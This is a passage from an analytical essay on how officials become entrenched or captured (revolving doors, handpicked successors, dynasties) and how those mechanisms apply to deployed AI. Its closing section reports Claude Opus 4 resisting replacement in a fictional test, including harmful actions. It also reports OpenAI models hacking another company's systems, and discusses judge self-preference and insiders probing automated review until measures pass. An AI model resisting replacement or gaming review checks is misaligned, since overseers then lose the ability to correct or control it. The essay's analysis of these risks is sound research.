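Agencies differ in more than the number of employers, and no general verdict on the revolving door fits all of them. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a review of the research, likewise finds that whether the practice looks desirable can depend on the agency or department.

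### What contacts are worth

Former officials who become lobbyists often say that clients pay for their expertise, not their friends. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tests this claim on Washington lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress. When a senator leaves office, his former aide keeps her knowledge of health policy and Senate procedure but no longer has a friend in the Senate. If clients pay only for expertise, her lobbying revenue should not change.

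When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24%. For the typical lobbyist this was about $182,000 a year, counting the full value of each contract even if colleagues shared the work. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 and compared these lobbyists with others whose former employers, in the same party and chamber, were still in office. The drop came within six months and lasted. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, so it is unlikely that senators who were losing influence simply had lobbyists who were already losing business. Lobbyists lost a good deal of revenue when the departing senator had sat on the finance or appropriations committees, but there was no measurable loss when the departing politician had sat on none of the powerful committees.

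This is fairly encouraging for designed turnover, because contacts lose their value when they leave office too. Under a limit of three two-year terms, the last colleagues of a legislator who serves all three will have left the chamber four years after she does. Some will have moved to the other chamber, but her contacts still go out of date quickly. This fits Strickland and Crosson's argument that turnover reduces what former members can earn as lobbyists.

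When only the head of a regulatory agency has a fixed term, she leaves behind a permanent staff who may remember her for twenty years, some of whom she promoted. Frequent changes at the top then produce more former heads who can sell their contacts inside the agency, and those contacts can last because the staff don't rotate.

### Waiting periods, bans and pensions

The usual remedy, a cooling-off period, works best against the sale of contacts. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients for a year. But *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, notes that he could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes.

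A short wait does much less to prevent leniency. If a job would pay an official $100,000 a year more for ten years than she could otherwise earn, a one-year ban on taking it removes only a tenth of the reward. The wait has to be long enough for whoever promised the reward to lose interest or power. For Indian judges that might be five years, the longest a government can go between elections, so a government that gained from a ruling would have to face the voters before it could reward the judge.

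Longer or wider bans may discourage good people from taking the job. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that regulators may accept a modest salary because they expect to earn more later. deHaan and colleagues expect that if the SEC barred its lawyers from moving to private-sector jobs, it would have to pay more or struggle to attract the best ones. Even Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found clear leniency, warn that restrictions might put talented people off becoming examiners.

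Bank regulators already have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the better educated left sooner. PBS reports that Seru, one of the researchers who collected these figures, thinks banning regulators from later industry jobs would be devastating for agencies that depend on a supply of talent. These warnings are plausible, but they are predictions based on pay and career patterns, not comparisons of recruitment before and after a ban.

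The design of a restriction can also distort careers. In the US federal government, many senior staff are barred from contacting their old agency for a year after leaving only if their pay was above a certain level. An official who plans to leave may therefore turn down a raise to stay below that level.

Narrower bans might avoid some of this. Kempf suggests barring analysts only from firms they have recently rated. In her sample, 27% of analysts joined a leading bank but only 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated, so the narrower ban would have allowed about half of these moves. It would work less well for patent examiners, who see applications from so many law firms that barring them from all of those firms would nearly bar them from the profession.

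De Chiara and Schwarz propose making a regulator's permission to work for a regulated firm depend on what the regulator reported. For example, an inspector who had found violations at a factory could go to work there, while one who had cleared it could not. In their model, a conditional rule usually does better than a blanket ban, because skilled regulators keep most of their career options. But the conditional rule would penalise an inspector who honestly cleared a well-run factory, and it might tempt others to invent violations.

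A pension can spare officials the need for another job, but unless it comes with conditions, they can draw the pension and take the job as well. It is more useful if an official would forfeit it by joining a firm she had overseen. If the pension were $60,000 a year, the firm would have to pay at least that much extra to tempt her. The state could keep the pension small where the jobs on offer are only slightly better than the alternatives, but matching a Wall Street salary would be expensive.

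### When a shorter term increases capture

The inspector model can include capture by a future employer. With terms of T years and a capture rate of k, an inspector who starts honest spends about kT/2 of his time captured by the developer. Suppose also that a share j of inspectors spend the last L years of their term trying to please a future employer. This adds jL captured years to each term, so the total share of time is about

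kT/2 + jL/T

Shortening the term reduces capture by the developer but increases capture by future employers, because inspectors spend a larger part of each term looking for work. Total capture is lowest at T = √(2jL/k), which is about 3.2 years if k is 0.1 as before and half of all inspectors spend their last year pleasing a future employer. With three-year terms the city has a captured inspector about 32% of the time, and with one-year terms about 55%. The sum double-counts inspectors who are serving both the developer and a future employer, but this barely changes the best interval. Once losses from handovers are included, the city's best interval rises from 2.2 years to about 3.9.

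These numbers are invented, but the formula implies that a shorter term is more likely to increase capture where outside interests take a long time to win an official over (small k) and many officials leave for firms they oversee (large j). If the hope of a job makes officials stricter, as it seems to have done at the SEC, the second part of the sum becomes a benefit and the argument for longer terms weakens.

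A longer single term reduces the number of departures and, if the appointee is old enough, means that they leave close to retirement. It can also help an industry to plan. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) models public utilities and finds that firms have little incentive to invest when managers and regulators serve short terms that end together. A company that builds a power station needs regulators to let it recover the cost over decades, and a regulator who is about to leave has little reason to keep such a promise. In the model, staggered terms and the chance of a later job in the industry can both help, but the same job could also reward a regulator for letting the company charge too much.

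An official's next job may matter more than the length of her term. A telecoms commissioner serving a three-year term in a country with three phone companies will soon need a new job, and those companies are the obvious employers. A teacher who inspects schools for two years also leaves office quickly, but if she has a legal right to return to her old teaching job, she doesn't need a favour from anyone.

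## Handpicked successors, families and party machines

A retired commissioner who takes a job with a phone company no longer decides who gets a licence. A powerful president or mayor can keep more influence after leaving office by arranging for a successor who will serve the same people. In the inspector model, he can raise the inheritance, q, by choosing someone who will take orders. If he keeps control of a party, a fortune or the security services, he can also punish a successor who stops obeying. Where the same party or family always fills the post, q can stay close to 1 even if the old and new office-holders dislike each other.

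### Successors who obeyed and successors who did not

Handpicking the next president was the least successful way around a term limit in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues. The survey counts only successors who were widely seen as easy to control, for example because they were close relatives or had little experience.

A handpicked successor can be hard to get elected. Daniel arap Moi had ruled Kenya since 1978 and could not run again in 2002. To succeed him, he chose Uhuru Kenyatta, the son of the country's first president and a newcomer to politics who Moi thought could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party who had been waiting for their own turn left and joined the opposition, which won both the presidency and a majority in parliament.

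Vladimir Putin had more control over his chosen successor in 2008. Dmitry Medvedev had never run for office before and owed his victory to Putin's endorsement. He had promised to nominate Putin as prime minister if he won (Defense One, 2020). As president, Medvedev had the formal power to dismiss Putin. But Putin also led the ruling party, which held more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and many senior security officials owed their careers to him, so Medvedev would have had few allies against him.

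Rafael Correa of Ecuador seems to have had a similar plan in 2017, but it failed within months. His party's candidate, Lenín Moreno, had been his vice-president for six years. After Moreno won, Correa moved to Belgium. Moreno stripped the new vice-president, a close ally of Correa, of his duties and won a struggle for control of the party. In February 2018 he held a referendum in which nearly two-thirds of voters restored a two-term limit, barring Correa from running for president again.

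Versteeg and colleagues give two reasons for Putin's success: Medvedev stayed loyal, and the constitution let Putin return after one term away. But Correa could have returned too, because his allies had removed Ecuador's term limit starting with the 2021 election. If anything, this gave Moreno a reason to act against him before then. A more important difference is that Putin stayed in government and led a party that obeyed him, while Correa left office and then the country. Moreno also had more to lose by staying loyal than Medvedev did, since he had inherited heavy debts and prosecutors were investigating people close to Correa.

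A leader may trust a relative more than a colleague. In Azerbaijan, Heydar Aliyev made his son Ilham prime minister in 2003, and Ilham became president after fraudulent elections that year. The family kept the presidency, but Heydar died within two months, so we don't know whether Ilham would have taken orders from him.

### Mexico's single term

After his presidency ended in 1928, Plutarco Elías Calles picked Mexico's next four presidents and directed the first three from behind the scenes. The fourth, Lázaro Cárdenas, sent him into exile. According to Americas Quarterly's *In Mexico, the Presidential "Dedazo" Is Weaker Than It Seems*, his exile established a new rule that a president could choose his successor but had to give up power when he left office. The privilege of choosing a successor is known as the *dedazo*, after the pointing of a finger.

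Calles founded the party that later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. For most of that time, each president served six years and could never hold the office again.

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) explains why ambitious politicians accepted this arrangement. A dictator can promise a rival a share of power if the rival stops plotting, but has no reason to keep the promise once the rival has disbanded his supporters. A rival who foresees this will keep plotting. Calles won over the other revolutionary warlords by ruling out re-election, including his own, which gave them a reason to wait.

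Suppose a minister values the presidency at 100. A coup has a 20% chance of success, and the effort of organising it reduces his expected gain by 10, so the coup is worth 10. If the president means to stay for life, loyalty gets the minister nothing, so he does better to plot. If the president must leave soon and the minister has a one-in-five chance of succeeding him, loyalty is worth nearly 20, which is more than the coup. In Magaloni's own model, the party also offers smaller posts that become more valuable over time, so it can keep the loyalty of people who will never be president.

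Term limits gave the party more of these posts to hand out. From the 1930s, members of Congress could not serve consecutive terms either, so every legislator soon needed another job, and the party controlled most of the good ones. The limits kept individual politicians from becoming entrenched but made them dependent on an entrenched party.

The president did not have an entirely free choice of successor. Cárdenas preferred Francisco Múgica, a fellow left-winger, but business interests and state governors objected, so he settled on the more moderate Manuel Ávila Camacho. A new president might therefore have different policies from the old one, but he still needed the support of the same party.

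The single term had some benefits. Before the revolution, Porfirio Díaz had ruled Mexico for most of 35 years, and his refusal to leave helped start a war in which perhaps a tenth of the population died. After Cárdenas, no president had to exile his predecessor in order to govern, and none ruled for life. Rivals within the party took turns instead of fighting, and a bad president was gone in six years. Mexicans who wanted a different party in power gained much less. According to the Hoover Institution, the PRI could credibly threaten to punish places that voted against it, so no locality wanted to be the first to do so.

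It is hard to say how much the single term itself prolonged the party's rule. Magaloni found that party dictatorships between 1950 and 2000 outlasted military ones, as her theory predicts, but most of them changed leaders less regularly than Mexico did.

The *dedazo* lost much of its value once the opposition could win. The PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and regained it in 2012. In 2017 President Enrique Peña Nieto revived the custom and, as Latinoamérica21 describes, got his party to change its internal procedures to favour his finance minister, José Antonio Meade. Meade lost the 2018 election to Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Morena, a newer party.

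### Who fills the bags

In fifteenth-century Florence, the nine members of the city's highest council served for only two months. Officials drew their names by lot from bags, and the law barred anyone who had served recently or whose close relatives had. The system was still vulnerable to capture because somebody had to decide which names went into the bags.

After Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his allies controlled the small committee that chose which names went into the draw for office. For long periods the committee put in only a few names for each draw, so it could largely settle the result beforehand. Cosimo held the highest post on the council for a total of only six months, but he dominated Florence until he died in 1464. His bank's money helped, since many leading citizens owed him money or favours. The short terms probably helped him too, because a man who served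 for two months had no time to build a following.

In 1465 Florence went back to drawing names for office from full bags, and within months a critic of the Medici won the highest post. The following year the draw by chance favoured the family's friends, who used their two months in office to bring back the handpicked lists. The Medici kept control until 1494.

When officials are drawn at random from a pool of names, the chance that the next office-holder serves the Medici equals the share of Medici supporters in the pool, whoever held the post before. If the pool included all eligible citizens and one in ten supported the family, supporters would get about a tenth of the posts. If the family's friends choose the names, nearly everyone in the pool can be a supporter, and the draw only decides which supporter gets the job.

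Party machines in American cities controlled nominations. Charles Murphy led Tammany Hall, the Democratic Party's organisation in Manhattan, from 1902 until he died in 1924, though he was never mayor. Tammany chose candidates and found city jobs for its supporters, who then worked to elect those candidates.

Like outgoing presidents, Murphy often failed to control the people he had chosen. Two mayors elected with his support, George McClellan Jr. and William Gaynor, refused to hand out jobs as he wanted. But Tammany could withhold its nomination, as it did from Gaynor in 1913. That same year William Sulzer, a governor elected with Tammany's help, defied Murphy over appointments and the choice of candidates, and the state legislature impeached and removed him. The charges, mainly about undeclared campaign money, had some substance, but the legislators probably would not have pursued an obedient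 governor so eagerly.

Tammany was less secure than the Medici because New Yorkers could vote for someone else. They elected reform mayors in 1901 and 1913, though each served only one term. After a defeat, Tammany still had its local organisers and some of its patronage jobs, so it could wait for the next election.

### Families in office

The best evidence on whether term limits break up political families comes from the Philippines. Its 1987 constitution limited members of the House of Representatives and provincial governors to three consecutive three-year terms, but let them return after one term away. *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* (Querubin 2013) traced family ties among nearly 7,000 candidates between 1946 and 2007 by matching surnames within provinces. This method works unusually well in the Philippines because a Spanish governor assigned different surnames to different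 towns and families in 1849.

The first 83 members of the House to reach the limit left in 1998, and relatives took over 36 of their seats. Some relatives held the seat only until the former member could return. In Cebu City, Nancy Cuenco replaced her husband Antonio for one term, and then he returned for another nine years. Other families gained a second office. When Pedro Romualdo of Camiguin reached his limit in the House, he became governor and his son took his seat. Nine years later both had reached their limits, so they swapped offices.

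To estimate the effect of the limits, Querubin compared politicians in their third term, who could not run again after 1987, with those in their second, who could. He then compared this difference with the one from 1946 to 1972, when there were no limits. The limits clearly removed individuals from their posts. But when he counted a family as still in power if any member was in the House, the Senate or a governor's office, the effect fell by more than 80% for House members' families and almost vanished for governors' families. Neither of these family effects was statistically significant.

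The limits may still have had some effect on families. In one alternative comparison, which accounted for the longer terms before 1972, the limits weakened the hold on power of House members' families, but only about half as much as they weakened individuals' hold. But Querubin could not count politicians who moved to posts such as mayor or vice-governor, so families probably kept more power than his figures show.

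Statistics on who holds office can hide this kind of inheritance. *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) found that term limits greatly increased the number of women elected as mayors in the Philippines, but the whole increase came from female relatives of term-limited incumbents.

Long service itself seems to help relatives into office. *Political Dynasties* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder, 2009) studied members of the US House of Representatives at their first attempt at re-election. Among those who won by less than 2.5 points, 8.2% later had a relative enter Congress, compared with 3.6% of those who lost by the same margin. As in the Italian study of close mayoral races, family talent is unlikely to explain the difference. But the average case dates from the 1880s, and the effect may be smaller today.

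Rossi's study of Argentina, also called *Political Dynasties*, found a similar result using an actual lottery. When democracy returned in 1983, Congress randomly assigned its members terms of different lengths, and those who stayed longer were more likely to have a relative in a later Congress.

These findings suggest that shorter careers should mean fewer dynasties, which seems to conflict with the evidence from the Philippines. But the American study compared members who left after one term with members who stayed, and a three-term limit still lets politicians stay past their first term. Unlike a politician who has just been defeated, one who reaches a limit may also still be popular, and has had years to prepare a daughter or brother to take over.

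Imee Marcos, a daughter of the former dictator Ferdinand Marcos, cited Querubin's study as a reason to abolish term limits. A columnist for Rappler replied that she had misunderstood it. Querubin does think that limits may have strengthened some dynasties by bringing more relatives into politics. But the families' power also came from land, jobs and control of state money, and abolishing the limits would leave those in place. The limits did little to curb the Marcos family itself. In 2007 Imee's brother took her House seat and a cousin replaced him as governor.

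### Keeping the old interest out

The obvious remedy for dynasties is to ban relatives from running. The Philippine constitution prohibits political dynasties "as may be defined by law", but 23 years after its adoption Congress, where dynasties were strong, had still not defined them. According to the Inquirer's *Political Dynasties and the Realities of Power*, some proposals would bar close relatives from running, while others would only stop them from holding office in the same place at the same time. A ban on holding office simultaneously would have affected the Romualdos, who held two offices at once, but not the Cuencos, who took turns in one.

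Bans on relatives can keep a particular family from holding on to an office. Guatemala's constitution bars close relatives of the president from succeeding him, and in 2011 Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom so that she could run. The courts kept her off the ballot anyway. But such a ban does not stop a president from backing a friend. Querubin found that members of other established dynasties often won the seats that term limits opened, so excluding one family may let in another.

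Choosing by lot works better if nobody can control the list of candidates. Suppose a city drew its inspectors from a pool in which one candidate in ten already served the developer. With five-year terms, it would have a captured inspector about 29% of the time, compared with 83% if nine out of ten captured inspectors had captured successors. But a lottery ignores differences in ability, so it is better suited to choosing among qualified inspectors than to choosing a president.

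Open primaries let voters, rather than party leaders, choose a party's candidate. New York adopted them in December 1913, after voters had punished Tammany for removing Sulzer, who had campaigned for open primaries. Yet four years later Murphy's candidate for mayor won both the primary and the election. When few people vote in a primary, an organisation that can bring its own supporters to the polls has a large advantage, and a famous surname probably helps too.

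Morena tried something similar to a primary when López Obrador could not run again in 2024. GZERO Media's *AMLO wants a popular successor* describes the party's plan to choose its candidate through five opinion polls. López Obrador never openly endorsed anyone, but his supporters understood that he preferred Claudia Sheinbaum, and she beat her nearest rival by 13 points. A popular president may not need to control the nomination if voters want to support the person he prefers.

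Sheinbaum does not seem to have become López Obrador's puppet. Mexico News Daily (2025) reported that after a year in office she had gained authority that her critics had doubted she would have. But Morena controlled both houses of Congress and faced little serious opposition, so her independence from him did not weaken the party's hold on power.

Another option is to appoint an outsider. Many medieval Italian cities hired a chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from a different city, usually for a year or less. He brought his own judges and guards, and had to stay after his term until auditors had examined his conduct. He arrived with few local friends and would soon go home, so the city's factions had less to offer him. But local people still decided whom to hire, and powerful families eventually took over many of these cities. Similarly, if a national ministry appoints a city's inspectors,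 the developer has a reason to make friends there.

### When a new person means a new interest

A successor is most likely to serve a different interest if he can win the post, keep it and find his next job without help from the people who backed his predecessor. Moreno needed Correa's party to become president, but afterwards Correa could not dismiss him or do much to harm him. A Mexican legislator in the 1950s depended on the PRI for both his seat and his next job, so replacing him every three years did not make legislators more independent of the party.

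The successor may also break with a patron but remain tied to the patron's party. Cárdenas ended Calles's control of the presidency by exiling him, but he kept the party Calles had founded and brought workers' and peasants' organisations into it. The party stayed in power for another six decades.

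## Which forms of entrenchment apply to deployed AI systems

Replacing Mexico's president every six years did not remove his party from power, and replacing an AI model can similarly leave its developer entrenched. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen payments for fraud. Every year or so, the developer withdraws the model and the bank moves to a newer version. After five years, the bank has used four models, all from the same developer, and the bank's staff have built their tests, forms and appeal procedures around that developer's products.

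In this example, the individual model is easy to remove, the developer is harder, and the procedures may be hardest because they could survive a change of developer. Retiring models on a schedule removes only the models. The table lists the main ways human office-holders become entrenched or captured, with a verdict on each.

| Mechanism | Does it apply to AI systems in use? | Where the problem mainly lies |
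|---|---|---|
| Reliance and the cost of switching | Yes | The developer and the procedures |
| Users' attachment | Yes, mostly in products that people talk to | The model |
| Records built up on the job | Yes, though software can hand them over easily | Whoever holds the records |
| Influence over the successor | Probably, but nobody knows how strongly | The developer's line of models |
| A relationship with an outside interest | Differently, because copies share the same weaknesses | The model, in every post it fills |
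| Ageing | Only in that its knowledge goes out of date | The model |
| Ambition and the hope of a later job | Not to the model, but to people around it | Staff of the developer and the customer |
| Refusal to leave | Only in fictional tests so far | The model |
| Rules that a later government can exploit | In theory | The procedures |

### Reliance, attachment and records

A bank that replaces its fraud-screening model has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff who have learned when to distrust the old model. Suppose switching costs $1 million, and a rival's model would prevent an extra $400,000 of fraud a year. If the bank expects to use the new model for only two years, it would prevent $800,000 of fraud, which is less than the cost of switching, so the bank does better to keep the less effective model.

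The developer can end this by withdrawing the model, and it often has good reason to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. But for a bank that has to switch, the same developer's next model will usually require the fewest changes. In that case, retiring the model does not weaken the developer's hold on the bank. Large customers can still drop a developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026.

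Many businesses already rely on these systems for routine work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, and companies were building it into their workflows. This suggests that a lot of work would stop if Claude became unavailable, though it doesn't show how easily a rival could replace it.

Users' attachment to particular models protects those models from replacement. Anthropic acknowledges that some users find a specific model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable. Protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it in 2025. A payment screener is unlikely to inspire this loyalty because its users rarely talk to it.

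Knowledge is easier to pass on from a deployed model than from a human official. An experienced inspector takes much of what she knows with her when she leaves, but a bank can copy a model's notes and past decisions to the model's successor in minutes. The bank can do this only if it holds the records. If they are on the developer's servers in a form that other models cannot use, the bank has another reason to keep the current model.

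The notes can also pass on mistakes. If the old model recorded that a money launderer's company is trustworthy, a new model that reads the note may approve the company's payments without checking them. As with auditors' handover files, it might help to pass on the facts and leave out the old model's assessments.

### Models that help to make their successors

A departing model can't appoint its successor, as a departing president might, but it may do much of the work of building and testing the next model.

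Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

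These figures describe who does the work, and people can still decide what the next model should be like. But supervision gets harder as the amount of work grows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the bottleneck. The trend is also hard to measure, since Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

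One safeguard is to bring in outsiders. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several other organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. They would be better placed than Claude to notice if a new model had inherited a fault from an old one.

### Traits that pass through training data

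Developers commonly train one model on the outputs of another, a practice known as distillation. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can transmit traits that the data never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model that favoured a particular animal generated data, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out explicit references to the animal. A "student" model trained on this data came to favour the same animal. The effect seemed to require a shared base model, because it did not appear between models that had started from different weights.

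Tang and colleagues found that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They worked mainly with models of 160 million parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards, and counted how many students named the animal more readily than every comparison model trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students did, and their chance of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order, the share was 19% and the median rise was less than one point.

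The base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which carry more information than a list of numbers. The preference then passed between models with different bases in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher with a different base passed on more of the preference than a teacher with the student's own base.

Other researchers think the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small add-on to a model, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around a question. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Tang and colleagues did get a trait to pass when they trained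 all the weights of a small model, so the dispute remains open. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds that transfer is weaker between different models, because part of the signal is specific to each one.

A preference for wolves is very different from loyalty to a fraudster, and none of these experiments measured capture. They do suggest that it could be hard to stop a new model from inheriting an old one's traits by filtering the training data. The risk is probably greatest when a developer builds the new model from the same base as the old one, which is also convenient.

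### Judges that favour their own work

Developers also use models to grade other models' answers, and the grades can influence which version they train further or release. A grader that scores similar models higher would then favour successors like itself, much like a retiring official who sits on the panel that interviews her replacements.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias with eight recent models and 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 positions and appeared in all eight models, including those whose answers usually ranked near the bottom.

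Hiding the authors' names therefore does not remove the bias, and in a further test the bias became slightly weaker when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names. But the other judges in this study were also language models, and the researchers had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 study based on 2,245 human-written CVs, reports that the same kind of bias can distort the assessment of job applicants.

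A successor is related to the retiring model but is not the same model, so evidence about model families is more relevant. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older families and never let a model judge its own answers. Judges still gave their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave it. Much of this difference was associated with familiarity, as the estimated effect shrank by 61% when the researchers controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge.

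Some of the earlier evidence for self-preference was weaker than it looked. A model acting as judge may choose badly between two answers because it doesn't know the subject. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this by comparing how often a judge preferred its own bad answer with how often it preferred an equally bad answer from another model. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

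But ignorance is about as worrying as favouritism when a model helps select its successor. If the old model can't recognise one of its own mistakes, it may approve a new model that makes the same one. Using judges from several developers, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, should help with either problem, provided the judges don't all miss the same things.

### One system in thousands of posts

The people who build, sell and buy a model may have pensions to protect or relatives who need jobs, though the model itself does not. A civil servant who chooses a ministry's screening system, for example, might hope to work for the developer later. Cooling-off periods are therefore still useful, but they have to apply to the civil servant rather than the software.

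Ageing also affects models differently. A judge's abilities may decline, whereas a model with fixed weights will have the same abilities in ten years, but the world around it will change. A model trained before a new type of fraud appeared may miss it, which is a reason to update or replace the model but has little to do with capture.

The bribery deals described earlier need two people who expect to meet again, but someone who wants to cheat a model may need only wording that gets a bad payment approved. Wording that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so rotating copies of the same model between branches is unlikely to help. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) cites evidence that some tricks also work on models from other developers.

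Filling many posts with copies of one model also makes it more likely that most of them are captured at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 building inspectors, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured. About 100 will be captured, and the chance that more than half will be is practically zero. If one model fills all 1,000 posts and has a 10% chance of being captured, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 inspectors serve the same developer.

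But a fault shared by every copy of an AI system can be easier to correct. An investigator who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them, and an engineer may be able to fix them all in a day, whereas a country with 100 corrupt human inspectors would have to catch them one at a time.

### Would a model resist being replaced?

Some presidents have tried to stay in office, and developers have tested whether a model might similarly try to avoid being replaced. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in a fictional test scenario where it might be taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but when the scenario left it no other option, it sometimes took seriously harmful actions. Anthropic says that some other Claude models have also behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement.

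These tests show what a model may do in a situation researchers designed to be difficult. They don't measure how often such situations arise in practice, and they are not evidence that any model has delayed its own retirement. A model also has no party, fortune or army, so its power to resist replacement depends on what people let it use, though that power may be growing. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in 2026. No one has established that they did so to avoid being replaced.

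Claude Opus 4 objected most when its replacement would not share its values. This matters for designed turnover because users of a captured model need a successor with different values, so resistance could be strongest where replacement would do the most good.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the problem by training models to respond better to the prospect of retirement and by making retirement less final. It has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, and the model's answers about retirement were generally neutral. This is mildly encouraging, but calm answers in an interview are weak evidence of how a model would act under pressure.

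### Review rules that outlast a government

The rules people build around an AI system may be its most durable part. A language model can give different answers to similar cases, so a government that uses one needs standard tests, thresholds and records to show that its decisions are lawful. Peterson argues that these rules can help a later government abuse its power.

Suppose a new president wants a regulator to harass his opponents while appearing to follow the law. In a traditional agency, he would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. If the agency relies on an automated review, his staff can submit a draft order, see why the system flags it, then reword and resubmit it until it passes. The more consistent the review is, the more they learn from each attempt.

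In Peterson's model, the chance that such a president finds a damaging measure that passes review is

p = 1 − e^(−(b + ηxs))

Here x is how much of the administration uses the system, s is how standardised its review rules are, and b is the risk from hidden routes that don't involve the system. The number η measures how much insiders gain from repeated attempts, and good safeguards lower it. Because x and s are multiplied together, standardised rules do little harm in one small office but much more across a whole government.

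Standard rules also make openly illegal acts easier to detect. If F is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the president gets his way by one route or the other with probability

1 − (1 − F)e^(−(b + ηxs))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that x is 0.5, η is 1, b is zero and F is 0.5(1 − s)². With no standardisation, the president succeeds 50% of the time. With s at 0.5, this falls to about 32% because open abuse has become much harder. With full standardisation, it rises to 39%, and all of his successes come from measures that pass review.

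Replacing the language model every year would not change this result if each new model had to apply the same tests. Changing the government might not help much either. Peterson expects a later democratic government to repair only part of the system, because rebuilding procedures that public services depend on is expensive. The weakness could therefore remain after the push to cut costs has ended.

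He does not conclude that governments should stop keeping records, because records help outsiders challenge decisions. Detailed and predictable feedback, however, mainly helps insiders get round the rules. A government could limit how many drafts a minister's office may submit, separate the people who test measures from those who carry them out, and make appeals fast enough to reverse a bad decision before it does much damage.

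Peterson's argument is theoretical and includes no data on governments that have used such systems. He also accepts that clearer rules might shrink the grey area a president could exploit, and that standardisation would not backfire if they shrank it fast enough.

### When nobody has to die

Death has ended the rule of many people whom nobody could remove, such as Cosimo de' Medici. Rulers also struggle to find heirs who share their aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the full range of human mental work, might remove both limits. Software does not age, and engineers can compare copies with a stored original to correct any drift. A regime could record its aims in detail and use such systems to pursue them for an extremely long time. The paper claims that this would be technically feasible, not that it will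 happen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route. Governments have had to take some account of their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over that work, people lose this influence even if nobody seizes power and no AI system disobeys an order.

Permanence can have benefits. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a state's goals can change when its decision-makers do, so other countries have reason to doubt its promises. A system that nobody could alter might keep a peace treaty more reliably than a series of presidents would, though it would be just as reliable in keeping a bad law.

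One reply to the lock-in argument is that developers replace models far faster than countries replace officials. Few mayors leave office within 16 months, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Ansari and colleagues were reporting tests of Claude Opus 5 by September 2026.

Fast replacement shortens capture even if most successors inherit it. In the inspector model, with an inheritance of 0.9 and five-year terms, a spell of capture lasted nearly 48 years. With a new AI model every year and the same inheritance, it would last about nine and a half. But if old models help to build, train and approve new ones, the inheritance could be higher than 0.9. At 0.99, the spell would last about a century even with annual replacement.

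The reply also depends on someone continuing to replace the models. Developers do so now because they compete for customers and because old models cost money to run. A government without serious rivals could decide to keep the system it had. A human regime that stopped choosing successors would end when its leaders died, but stored weights do not wear out, so nothing in the software would force such a government to replace its system.

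## What happened when AI systems were retired or replaced

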